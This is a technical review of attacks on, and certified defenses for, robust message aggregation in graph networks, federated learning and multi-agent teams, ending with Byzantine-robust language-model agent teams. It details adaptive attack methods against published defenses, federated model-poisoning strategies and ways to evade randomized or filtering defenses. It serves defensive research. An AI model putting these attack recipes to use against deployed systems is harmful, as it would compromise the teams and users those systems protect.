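Mujkanovic and colleagues asked how much of the robustness reported for graph networks would hold against an attacker who knows the defense. Before running any experiments, they sorted 49 published defenses into categories and selected seven to attack, usually the most cited in each category. They listed the median networks of Chen and colleagues but did not attack them. The robust aggregator they chose was the Soft Median, the weighted average that favors messages close to the coordinate-wise median.

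Their attacker knew the model, its weights, the data and every defensive measure. For comparison, they also found harmful edges for an ordinary graph network and applied those same edges to each defense. They measured robustness by the area under the curve of accuracy against the number of changed edges. When the attack targeted all test nodes at once, they counted only the area above the accuracy of a network that ignores the graph, because below that accuracy a defender would do better to ignore the graph too. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, a team without communication provides the same kind of baseline.

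Adapting the attack reduced measured robustness by 40% on average. Almost half of the defenses did worse than an undefended network under the strongest attacks on the whole test set. The low-rank filter fared worst, and its accuracy on Cora ML fell below 24% after the attacker changed 2% of the edges.

Mujkanovic and colleagues describe their method in six steps. The last column shows the method adapted to a receiver that takes a median or trimmed mean of messages.

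| Step | Attack on a graph network | Attack on a message aggregator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Understand the defense | Find out whether it filters edges, changes the training or changes the aggregator | Find $b$, the convention for even $n$ and the number of message rounds |
| 2. Probe for obvious weaknesses | Reuse edges that fooled a related model; try single edges exhaustively | Reuse messages that fooled a team using a mean; sample the reachable box |
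| 3. Run a gradient attack on the defense itself | Start with a cheap one-step attack, then use projected gradient descent | The same |
| 4. Repair the gradients | Stabilize, replace or remove the parts that block them, but only during the search | Optimize the aggregate directly, or use a surrogate gradient |
| 5. Change the loss | Use a margin instead of cross-entropy | The same, then check the return |
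| 6. Tune the attack | Adjust the number of steps, step size and optimizer | The same, plus the starting points |

Developing a first working attack took about half an hour for a defense that deletes edges between dissimilar nodes and three days for the low-rank filter. Reusing edges found against another defense sometimes worked, and it is a good test because it takes little effort. However, the attack built for the specific defense was the strongest in 15 of 16 comparisons.

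The fifth step matters more when one budget covers many victims. Geisler and colleagues found that cross-entropy uses much of the budget on nodes that are already misclassified, because the loss keeps rising as a wrong prediction becomes more confident. On PubMed, counting only correctly classified nodes in the loss doubled the accuracy drop from a greedy attack. For attacks that take many small steps, they use the hyperbolic tangent of the logit margin, which favors changes near the decision boundary and levels off once a node is confidently misclassified. An attacker whose false messages reach several receivers would have the same problem, and the same loss would keep the attacker from targeting receivers whose actions have already flipped.

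### Attacking the Soft Median

Besides giving distant nodes nonzero gradients, Mujkanovic and colleagues had to work around the Soft Median network's preprocessing, which spreads each node's connections over a wider neighborhood and then keeps only the 64 strongest. Possible new edges outside those 64 receive no gradient, so they removed this filter while searching for an attack and restored it for the final test.

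When they attacked single nodes in a network that used the Soft Median, the false neighbors they found had features more similar to the target's than those found against an undefended network. They suggest that this similarity keeps the Soft Median from treating the new neighbors as outliers. The same reasoning applies to messages, where a moderate false value can have as much effect as an extreme one and is harder to discount.

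The Soft Median was one of two defenses that kept some of their robustness in some settings, though less than its designers had reported. (Mujkanovic and colleagues call it the Soft Medoid in the text, but they tested the Soft Median.) Its remaining advantage against attacks on single nodes may still be overestimated, because they didn't test it against a brute-force search over single edges, which was usually the most effective attack in that setting. They skipped that search because recomputing the wider neighborhoods took too long.

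They plot the Soft Median's results before and after adaptation but don't state the values. Geisler and colleagues, who designed the Soft Median, give figures for a similar comparison. The table shows accuracy on Cora ML after the attacker changed 10% of the edges in a trained network. The middle row shows the effect of the preprocessing alone.

| Network | No attack | Edges chosen to fool an ordinary network | Edges chosen to fool this network |
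| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 82.7% | 64.5% | 63.5% |
| With wider neighborhoods | 84.2% | 67.4% | 64.5% |
| With wider neighborhoods and Soft Median | 82.4% | 75.2% | 69.0% |

The adaptive attack increased the Soft Median network's accuracy loss from 7.2 to 13.4 percentage points and reduced that network's lead over the ordinary network from 10.7 points to 5.5. The wider neighborhoods account for only one of those 5.5 points, so the aggregator itself still helped. The effects of the two attacks on the ordinary network differ by a point, which suggests that chance explains little of the change.

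Even an attack aimed directly at the defense could miss the most harmful edges. When Geisler and colleagues ran a greedy attack directly on the Soft Median network, accuracy fell only to 74.9%. The attack that could revise its earlier choices lowered it about six points further. Against the ordinary network, however, the greedy attack was slightly stronger. An experimenter who picked the better attack on an undefended model and then made it adaptive would therefore have overestimated the Soft Median's robustness.

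The advantage also depends on how many edges the attacker can change. With 1% of edges changed, all three networks scored between 79% and 80%. With 25% changed, the Soft Median network scored 61.5% and the ordinary one 47.8%. A classifier that ignores the graph gets about 60% on this dataset, so at 25% the Soft Median network gained almost nothing from the graph.

Geisler and colleagues also measured how far an attack moved the vectors inside the network. The Soft Median reduced this distance by 20% relative to a weighted sum. A related aggregator, the Soft Medoid, reduced it further but was not consistently more accurate under attack. As with team messages, limiting how far the aggregate moves does not determine how many decisions change.

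### Attacks on single nodes

An attack on one node is more like an attack on one receiver, because the whole budget goes into a single decision. Geisler and colleagues ran such attacks directly on each network. On Cora ML, with a budget equal to the target's number of neighbors, the attacks changed 96% of an ordinary network's predictions. They changed 58% for PPRGo, a network that gathers information from a wide neighborhood in a single step, and 42% for PPRGo with a Soft Median.

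The gap was much wider on Papers 100M, a graph with 111 million nodes. The attack changed 88% to 98% of PPRGo's predictions but only 25% to 33% of those made with the Soft Median. The Soft Median's figure barely changed as the budget rose from 10% to 100% of the target's neighbors. The attack's search may have failed, because the Soft Median gives distant vectors almost no gradient. The results don't prove it, since the targets differed between budgets, but the Soft Median is worth retesting with an attack that doesn't need gradients.

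*Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation* (Hou, Feng and colleagues, 2024) compares many graph networks under adaptive attacks, including attacks with budgets large enough that false neighbors outnumber honest ones. The table shows the percentage of targeted nodes in Cora ML that each network still classified correctly. RUNG is the paper's own defense.

| Edges changed, relative to the target's neighbors | 0% | 20% | 50% | 100% | 150% | 200% |
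| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary network | 82.7 | 40.7 | 12.0 | 2.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Soft Median | 80.0 | 72.7 | 62.7 | 46.7 | 8.0 | 8.7 |
| RUNG | 84.0 | 75.3 | 72.7 | 70.7 | 69.3 | 69.3 |
| Classifier that ignores the graph | 72.6 | 72.6 | 72.6 | 72.6 | 72.6 | 72.6 |

The Soft Median's performance drops most sharply between budgets of 100% and 150%. If the attacker only adds edges, a node with ten neighbors combines 11 honest vectors, including its own, with ten false ones at a budget of 100% and 15 at 150%. The collapse therefore occurs around the breakdown point, where false vectors begin to outnumber honest ones, although the match is only approximate because the Soft Median weights the vectors.

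The losses before that point matter more here, because a team under attack is supposed to have an honest majority. At a budget of 50%, fewer than a third of the vectors were false, but accuracy had fallen from 80.0% to 62.7%, ten points below a classifier that uses no information from neighbors. At a budget of 20%, the two were equally accurate. The margins of error are as large as 14 points, so the exact budget at which the two accuracies cross is uncertain, but the overall decline is clear. It is direct evidence that an attacker can change many decisions while a median-like aggregate stays bounded.

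Hou and colleagues explain the decline as a bias that builds up. A median minimizes the sum of distances to its inputs, so each input pulls on it with the same force regardless of distance. One false neighbor has a limited effect, but each additional one adds the same pull. Similarly, each compromised sender widens the median's reachable interval by one gap.

RUNG weakens the pull as the distance grows. Ignoring constant factors, an input at distance $y$ from the current estimate pulls with a force of

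$$y \ \text{ for a mean}, \qquad 1 \ \text{ for a median}, \qquad \max\!\left(0,\,1-\frac{y}{\gamma}\right) \ \text{ for RUNG},$$

where $\gamma$ is a threshold beyond which RUNG ignores the input completely. RUNG also ties each node's result to the node's own features. That probably explains why it levels off just below the classifier that ignores the graph, even when most neighbors are false.

RUNG would face a harder test if an attacker could write messages freely. Hou and colleagues found that attacks on RUNG had to use edges between similar nodes. A graph may not contain a node that is both harmful and similar enough to count, but a compromised sender can write a message that is both. RUNG would also ignore an honest teammate whose observation differs greatly from the receiver's, even though that teammate's message may be the one the receiver most needs.

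### What the graph results say about messages

The graph attackers in these studies can add or remove edges but can't change a node's contents. In Cora ML, for example, a false neighbor must be one of about 2,500 existing papers. A compromised sender with unrestricted messages can produce any vector in the reachable box, so with the same number of false inputs it has at least as much control over a single aggregate as a graph attacker. In this respect, the graph results probably understate the danger from compromised senders.

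Other differences make the graph attacker stronger. It can surround a node with false neighbors until they form a majority, which the threat model for teams rules out. Adding false neighbors leaves the honest vectors in place, but the attacker can also selectively delete honest neighbors, and attacks on the Soft Median did this more often than most attacks. The attacker also knows the whole graph, which corresponds to seeing every honest message in a team.

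A misclassification in a graph task also has no later effects, whereas a flipped action may do a team no harm or may cause worse problems later. The graph evidence therefore supports a claim about action flips, but it can't be used to estimate lost return.

### Federated learning

In federated learning, many clients train a shared model on their own data, and a server combines their updates, often using the median or trimmed mean exactly as defined earlier. An attacker who controls a client can send the server any vector, a freedom that graph attackers lack.

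The attack in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* tries to push every model parameter against the direction in which honest training would move it. Let $s_k$ be $+1$ if parameter $k$ would rise without the attack and $-1$ if it would fall, and let $z_k$ and $z'_k$ be its aggregated values without and with the attack. The attacker solves

$$\max \sum_k s_k\,(z_k - z'_k).$$

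Both aggregators treat each coordinate separately, so the best attack moves every coordinate to one end of its reachable interval, the lower end if $s_k=+1$ and the upper end if $s_k=-1$. The attacker can find this solution without computing how the changed model will behave.

The signs that make this corner harmful come from the direction of honest training. A deployed receiver has no training direction, so an attacker who alters messages needs the policy's gradient instead.

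Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021), in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, instead maximize how far the aggregate moves. Every compromised client sends the average honest update plus $\gamma p$, where $p$ is a fixed direction and $\gamma$ is a number that the attacker tunes against the known aggregator. The attacker therefore searches over one number instead of perhaps millions of coordinates. If $p$ has no zero coordinates, a large enough $\gamma$ again puts a median or trimmed mean at a corner of its box, and the signs of $p$ determine which corner.

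When the attacker doesn't know the aggregator, one version of the attack keeps the false update no farther from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. If there are many clients and their updates have many independent, normally distributed coordinates with equal variance, this limit lets the attacker shift every coordinate by about one standard deviation from the honest mean. With a fifth of the clients compromised, the upper end of the median's interval is only about 0.32 standard deviations above that mean, so the limit doesn't protect the median at all. It does restrict an attack on the trimmed mean, because the attacker needs values beyond the honest extremes to reach the end of the trimmed mean's interval.

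The damage then accumulates over training rounds, which has no direct counterpart in attacks after training. Suppose five clients want a single parameter to be 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and each reports the difference between its preferred value and the current one. The server takes the median of these reports and moves the parameter by a tenth of it. Honest training settles at 2. If the client that prefers 2 instead always reports a huge positive number, a parameter starting at 2 moves only to 2.1 in the first round, but it reaches 2.9 after 22 rounds and converges to 3, the upper end of the honest interval.

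A compromised sender in a deployed team could move the median of these five values from 2 to 3 in a single step, but it would have to send another false message to keep it there. The final error of a federated model is therefore weak evidence of how often a single false message flips an action. The set of aggregates the attacker can reach in one round and the method for reaching them do carry over from federated learning.

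The same distinction applies to reinforcement learning agents that exchange model parameters during training, as in *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Resilience there means that learning still succeeds, which doesn't establish whether the trained policy would withstand a false message about the current situation.

Tests with fixed attacks are also misleading in newer fields. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to defeat 12 defenses for language models, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

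## Guarantees that hold for every possible message

Even if an adaptive attack fails, a better one might succeed. A certificate rules this out for a single decision by proving that no message the attacker could send would change the receiver's action. For a receiver that uses a median, the first half of the proof only requires sorting, but the second half, which concerns the receiver's network, is harder.

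### A box around the received median

A receiver doesn't know which $f$ of its messages are false, so it can't compute the attacker's reachable set from the honest values. It can work backward from what it received instead. In one coordinate, sort the received values as $v_1 \le \dots \le v_n$, with $n$ odd and middle rank $r=(n+1)/2$. At least $r+f$ senders sent a value no larger than $v_{r+f}$, and at most $f$ of them lied. At least $r$ of the true values are therefore no larger than $v_{r+f}$, and neither is their median. The same count from the other end gives the lower limit, so the median without the attack lies in

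$$[\,v_{r-f},\; v_{r+f}\,].$$

Bounding each coordinate this way gives a box that contains both the unattacked median and the received median. If the receiver policy chooses the same action everywhere in the box, the attack has not changed the action.

The same count can start from clean messages, which gives a tester a box containing every median that an attacker could produce by taking over any $f$ senders. In the running example, the five clean messages have second coordinates 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 1. With $f=1$, the box is [1, 3] × [0.3, 0.6]. A car that goes when the second coordinate of the median exceeds 0.55 correctly fails the check, because the fifth sender can make it go by sending (2, 0.6). A car with a threshold of 0.65 passes because it stops everywhere in the box, so no single sender can make it go.

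For a trimmed mean with $f \le b$, the corresponding interval is

$$\left[\frac{1}{n-2b}\sum_{i=b+1}^{n-b} v_{i-f},\;\; \frac{1}{n-2b}\sum_{i=b+1}^{n-b} v_{i+f}\right].$$

With $b=1$, the second coordinate can be anywhere from 0.27 to 0.70, so the car with the threshold of 0.65 no longer passes. An actual message can cause this failure too. If the sender of (1, 0) raises its second coordinate to 5, the receiver keeps 0.5, 0.6 and 1, averages them to 0.7, and goes.

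If a receiver runs the check on live messages, an attacker can also make the check fail without changing the receiver's action. Suppose the fifth sender reports 0.9. The median is 0.6 and the car with the threshold of 0.65 correctly stops, but the box now reaches up to 0.9, so the check fails. If the car ignores its teammates whenever the check fails, one false message cuts it off from all of them.

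If the number of compromised senders $f$ is at most $(n-1)/4$, both ends of the live box stay within the range of the honest values. With more compromised senders, the attacker can push an end as far as the protocol allows. For nine messages, this guarantee holds with up to two compromised senders, although the median itself tolerates four.

### Bounds through the receiver's network

For a trained network, the receiver or tester needs an upper limit on the logit margin over the whole box. Interval bound propagation computes one layer by layer. Let $c$ be the center of the box and $\rho$ its half-width in each coordinate. A linear layer with weights $W$ and biases $q$ turns them into

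$$c' = Wc + q, \qquad \rho' = |W|\,\rho,$$

where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU is then applied to both ends of each interval. If the final upper limit on $\ell_a - \ell_{a_0}$ is negative for every alternative action $a$, the certificate holds. The calculation costs about as much as two ordinary passes through the network.

These limits can be very loose, because the method bounds each unit separately even when several depend on the same input. Suppose a car goes only if $u-w>0.65$, where $u=\max(0,z_1+z_2)$ and $w=\max(0,z_1)$. In the box above, $z_1$ is always positive, so $u-w$ equals $z_2$, which never exceeds 0.6, and the car always stops. Interval bounds allow $u$ to be as high as 3.6 and $w$ as low as 1, although both could happen together only if $z_1$ were 3 and 1 at the same time. The resulting upper bound on $u-w$ is 2.6, so the check fails.

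Cutting the range of $z_1$ into 41 equal pieces and checking each separately would make this certificate succeed. The exact solvers described earlier would prove it faster, since both ReLUs stay active throughout this box and the network is therefore linear there. In a deeper network, the interval bounds get looser with each layer, so a failed interval check is weak evidence of a real vulnerability. The natural next step after a failed check is to search the box for a harmful aggregate.

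### From one decision to a whole episode

If every receiver passes the check at every step of an episode, the attack can't change the return either. The first actions are the same as without the attack, so the next state and honest messages are the same, and so on until the episode ends. This assumes that agents don't remember aggregates or pass them on. If an agent has memory, its certificate must also cover the memory, and the bounds widen with each step.

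The guarantee covers a whole episode only if the check passes at every step. If each step of a 40-step Traffic Junction episode passes with a probability of 95%, independently of the others, all 40 pass in only 13% of episodes. In the rest, the attacker may be able to flip an action. One flip can cause a collision, and the checks made on the clean episode don't apply to the situations that follow.

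A lower limit on the return has to account for those situations. Mu, Ruan and colleagues (2023) therefore treat the two problems separately in *Certified Policy Smoothing for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They certify individual states by smoothing the policy (adding random noise to its inputs), then use a tree search to find a lower limit on the team's reward. They point out that changing one agent's action may not affect that reward, so an uncertified decision isn't necessarily dangerous. Their tests used teams of two and four agents. Larger teams would be difficult for any such search, since ten uncertified decisions between two actions can produce 1,024 different courses of events.

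### The Ablated Message Ensemble

Sun and colleagues' ensemble, AME, applies the robust rule to the actions the network outputs instead of the messages it receives, which avoids the need to bound the network. During training, the policy receives a random $k$ of the $n$ messages at each step. In deployment, the receiver runs the policy on every subset of $k$ messages and takes the action with the most votes or, if actions are continuous, the coordinate-wise median of the proposed actions.

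An attacker with $f$ compromised senders can influence only the subsets that contain a false message. The other $\binom{n-f}{k}$ subsets are clean. For continuous actions, the guarantee requires that clean subsets form a majority:

$$\binom{n-f}{k} > \frac12\binom{n}{k}.$$

By the theorem, each coordinate of the chosen action then lies between the lowest and highest values obtained from clean subsets. With nine agents, each receiver gets eight messages, and the condition is as follows.

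| Subset size $k$ | All subsets | Clean, $f=1$ | Clean, $f=2$ | Clean, $f=3$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| 2 | 28 | 21 | 15 | 10 (fails) |
| 3 | 56 | 35 | 20 (fails) | 10 (fails) |

With two compromised senders, $k=2$ just passes, since 15 of the 28 subsets are clean. $k=3$ fails because only 20 of 56 are clean. Subsets of one message always pass if most senders are honest, but a policy that sees one message at a time can't combine information from two teammates.

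The guaranteed range can still contain a bad action. With $k=2$ and two compromised senders, the attacker influences 13 of the 28 proposals. If it can push all 13 high enough, the median becomes the average of the two highest clean proposals. Sun and colleagues give the example of a car whose clean subsets suggest 40 or 50 miles per hour, so 45 is also safe. But if some clean subsets suggest steering left around an obstacle and others suggest steering right, an action in the middle of the range would steer the car into the obstacle.

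For discrete actions, the winning action needs more votes than there are subsets containing a false message:

$$u_{\max} > \binom{n}{k}-\binom{n-f}{k}.$$

In the same example, that means at least 14 of 28 votes. At least one clean subset must then have voted for the winner. The receiver can check this condition at every step, because the check requires only the votes and an assumed value of $f$.

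This theorem does not rule out action flips. Suppose that without an attack, 21 pairs of messages vote to stop and seven vote to go, and that all seven "go" pairs are clean under the coming attack. The attacker switches the 13 pairs it can influence to "go", which then wins by 20 votes to eight. The theorem's condition is met, since 20 is more than 13, and its conclusion is true, since clean pairs did vote to go. But the car goes when it would otherwise have stopped. A guarantee against any flip, whichever two senders the attacker controls, would require all 28 pairs to agree before the attack, because even a 27–1 vote could become a 14–14 tie.

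The box certificate is stricter than AME's guarantee. It proves that the receiver takes the same action it would have taken without the attack, while AME proves only that the policy might have taken that action after seeing some clean subset of the messages.

### What the ensemble guarantees about the return

AME's weaker guarantee about actions extends to whole episodes. If the discrete conditions hold at every step, every action the receiver takes is one that some clean subset would have produced. The attacked episode could therefore also have happened without an attack, with the policy drawing $k$ random messages per step, so its return can't be lower than the worst return possible in that case.

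That worst case includes the unluckiest draw of messages at every step. Sun and colleagues suggest estimating it by running the policy in training, but the lowest return in a sample of episodes is always equal to or higher than the true minimum, so the estimate is not a guarantee.

For continuous actions, the receiver's expected return from any state drops by at most

$$\frac{\epsilon_R+\gamma V_{\max}\,\epsilon_P}{1-\gamma}$$

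compared with the clean policy that sees random subsets. Here $\epsilon_R$ is the largest difference in immediate reward between two actions in the guaranteed range, $\epsilon_P$ measures how much those actions can change the probabilities of the next state, and $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible size of the return.

This limit is often too weak to be useful. If rewards are between −1 and 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, $V_{\max}$ can be 100, and an $\epsilon_P$ of only 0.01 allows a loss of 99. In a simulator with deterministic physics, two slightly different accelerations always lead to different next states. Then $\epsilon_P$ takes its maximum value of 2, however similar those states are, and the limit is larger than any possible return.

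### How AME performed

Sun and colleagues tested AME with $k=2$ in FoodCollector and in InventoryManager, a task in which ten distributors stock three products for 300 buyers. The distributors tell one another what their buyers asked for, and each loses points when its stock doesn't match demand. Sun and colleagues compared AME with an undefended policy and one trained against a learned attacker.

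With one or two compromised senders, AME's reward stayed close to its level without an attack. The undefended policy lost much of its reward, and under the learned attack it sometimes did worse than an agent that received no messages. With three compromised senders, the continuous guarantee no longer applies in either task, but AME still did better than both comparison methods.

The learned attacker trained with PPO on the negative of the victim's reward. It mapped its own observations to false messages and did not use gradients through the ensemble or the victim's weights, so it was white-box only in the looser sense described earlier.

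Where the theorems apply, they hold for any attacker. They don't apply to FoodCollector with three compromised senders, because 18 of the 28 message pairs then contain a false message, so the result depends heavily on the attacker. AME's good result in this case shows that the PPO attacker didn't change enough of those pairs' votes, but learned attackers can miss harmful inputs, as the Pong experiment described earlier showed. A vote has no useful gradient, so an attacker with the weights could instead choose a target action and maximize a smooth count of the pairs that favor it, using each pair's logit margin.

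A third test used agents that average one another's messages. Nine agents each saw a small patch of a handwritten digit, exchanged learned messages while moving around the image, and then classified it. Without a defense, the team was moderately robust to a few random messages, but false messages from a learned attack misled it badly. AME withstood the learned attacks and kept its accuracy when six of eight messages were random. Six is far more than the guarantee covers, so that result reflects the weakness of random messages at least as much as the strength of the defense.

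AME can also lower rewards when nobody attacks. If only one teammate has seen the receiver's food, its message appears in seven of the 28 pairs, and the other 21 can outvote those seven. Sun and colleagues found that larger subsets gave higher rewards without an attack but less protection against one. They recommend the largest $k$ that satisfies the continuous condition.

They also suggest removing suspicious messages first, which would allow larger subsets. With 30 agents and three compromised senders, the largest permitted subset size $k$ is 5. Removing one false message would raise it to 8. In a trial of 20 episodes, actions based on false messages were on average farther from the median action than those based on honest messages. But if the filter removes an honest message instead, the larger $k$ no longer satisfies the condition.

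### Randomized defenses

Running the policy on every subset can take a lot of computation in a large team, so AME has a version that draws $D$ subsets at random. The guarantee for continuous actions then holds with some probability at each step. With eight messages, two compromised senders and $k=2$, sampling 25 of the 28 pairs gives a majority free of compromised messages 86% of the time. The chance of this happening at every step of a 200-step FoodCollector episode is about one in ten trillion. Sun and colleagues criticize an earlier randomized defense for image classifiers because its chance of failure accumulates over steps, and the same criticism applies equally to their sampled version.

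In the experiments, reward under attack fell as $D$ decreased, but even $D=1$ did much better than no defense. With $D=1$, the receiver acts on one random pair of messages. A single compromised sender is in seven of the 28 pairs, so its message has no effect three times out of four.

An attacker who computes a gradient for one random draw will therefore usually get zero, and may conclude that the receiver is robust. The attacker should maximize its average score over the receiver's random choices, using the method described earlier for handling honest messages the attacker can't see. Each step should use the average gradient over several fresh draws.

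The outcome is the probability that an action flips, and small probabilities add up over an episode. In a 40-step Traffic Junction episode, the receiver's pair would include the single compromised sender's message about ten times.

Random sampling can even weaken a median. Suppose a receiver gets nine messages, two of them false, and at each step takes the median of three chosen at random. There is an 8.3% chance that both false messages are among the three, which gives the attacker complete control of the result. This happens at least once in 97% of 40-step episodes. The median of all nine messages always stays within the honest range.

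### Training on attacked messages

Adversarial training generates attacks during training so that the network learns to withstand them. It does not prove that the network is robust, but it can make the network easier to certify if the network learns to give the same answer across a region of inputs.

Tu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication*, tested message attacks on self-driving cars that share what they see as feature maps, the outputs of a layer inside a neural network. The receiver combines these maps to detect other vehicles. The attacker uses gradients through the receiver's network to choose how to change each number in a message, by at most 0.1. Random noise of that size had no effect. The table shows detection accuracy (average precision, in percent) in scenes with four cars.

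| False messages in training | Tested with 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 89.9 | 52.3 | 28.3 | 12.1 |
| 1 | 90.1 | 90.0 | 82.0 | 75.3 |
| 2 | 89.7 | 89.7 | 88.9 | 88.3 |
| 3 | 89.6 | 89.5 | 88.9 | 88.5 |

Training removed almost all of the damage and lowered accuracy only slightly when nobody attacked. Networks trained against one false message did worse against three, so the trainer has to anticipate the number of attackers.

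Sun and colleagues found no such benefit in their two tasks, where adversarial training was no more robust than undefended training. They suggest that the policy couldn't adapt because the false messages could differ greatly from the true ones and could come from any of several teammates. The training procedures also differed. Tu and colleagues computed a new perturbation for every training example, while in FoodCollector, Sun and colleagues alternated 200 rounds of training the attacker with 200 rounds of training the victim. A victim that faces one fixed attacker for that long may learn to resist only that attacker, much like the message filter that failed when Xue and colleagues retrained their attacker.

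A more varied set of attackers may help. According to the research news service AlphaGalileo, the method mentioned earlier that evolves a population of message attackers produced teams that coped with a range of perturbation sizes. The teams also kept some of this robustness on new tasks after a little fine-tuning.

Tu and colleagues also replaced the averaging step in their network with a median, without adversarial training. Their task was object detection, not reinforcement learning, but the experiment is a rare test of a median on learned messages against an attacker that knows the network.

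| Cars in the scene | No attack, mean / median | One false message, mean / median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 82.2 / 82.1 | 7.6 / 12.8 |
| 4 | 89.9 / 87.1 | 52.3 / 67.7 |
| 6 | 92.9 / 90.8 | 76.2 / 86.3 |

With four cars, the median lowered accuracy by three points in normal use and raised it by 15 under attack, but the attack still reduced accuracy by nearly 20 points. Gradient masking may explain some of the median's advantage, since the attack took only one gradient step per frame. But with a limit of 0.1, the attacker couldn't have affected many of the masked coordinates anyway.

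If a receiver uses a median of messages, a different form of adversarial training could compute the certificate box from clean messages and penalize the network for changing its action anywhere inside it. Arbitrary false messages can move the median only within this bounded box, which makes them closer to the small perturbations against which adversarial training worked for Tu and colleagues. An experiment would be needed to test whether a team could still learn to communicate well under this penalty, especially where honest agents disagree and the box is wide.

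### Small changes to every message

CroMAC, a method from Yuan and colleagues, addresses a different attacker, who can change every message but can move each number by at most $\epsilon$. An encoder turns each message into a mean and a variance, and the receiver combines them, giving more weight to messages with lower variance. Interval bounds then give lower limits on Q-values, so the agent can choose an action whose value remains highest in the worst case.

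The bounds are approximate. Interval bounds pass easily through the encoder, but the weighted combination isn't a linear layer, so Yuan and colleagues bound its error separately. This error bound includes the differences between the encoded messages, which don't shrink as $\epsilon$ does. The printed formula also subtracts two terms that should be added. In practice, they replace the error bound with $\kappa\epsilon$, where $\kappa$ is chosen by experiment, and 3 worked best in the task they examined. They then apply the bounds to an encoding of the true state and train the combined messages to resemble that encoding. A close resemblance makes robustness likely but doesn't prove it for any particular set of messages.

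The table gives success rates in percent for CroMAC and AME. The one-step attack at normal size is the one CroMAC trained against.

| Task and method | No attack | Several gradient steps | One step, normal size | One step, largest size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hallway, CroMAC | 93 | 92 | 91 | 66 |
| Hallway, AME | 98 | 43 | 62 | 10 |
| StarCraft, CroMAC | 65 | 53 | 59 | 34 |
| StarCraft, AME | 38 | 51 | 38 | 43 |

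CroMAC was much more robust than AME in Hallway, although the results at the largest size varied by as much as 39 points between runs. In StarCraft, AME was slightly ahead at that size. The attack altered every message, so no subset was clean and AME's theorems didn't apply.

The box around a median can cover both kinds of attack. If up to $f$ messages are arbitrary and every other number is off by at most $\epsilon$, the clean median lies in $[v_{r-f}-\epsilon,\; v_{r+f}+\epsilon]$. The car with the 0.65 threshold still passes if $\epsilon$ is at most 0.05.

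### Guarantees for teams of language models

Two papers from 2026 apply related ideas to teams of language-model agents. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* adapts an established consensus algorithm that discards extreme values before averaging, much like a trimmed mean. Its guarantees depend on which agents can receive each other's messages. Each receiver also decides how much confidence to place in another agent's answer, so a malicious agent can't set the confidence given to its own.

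In *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (2026), a manager agent collects answers to each subtask and picks the one most consistent with a sufficiently large group of the others. The proof assumes that malicious agents are a minority and that honest answers, represented as vectors, lie close to the correct one. According to the paper, the guarantee may fail when the quality of honest answers varies widely, and stronger adaptive attacks might then succeed. A median of messages has the same weakness, since the box that bounds it is widest when honest senders disagree.
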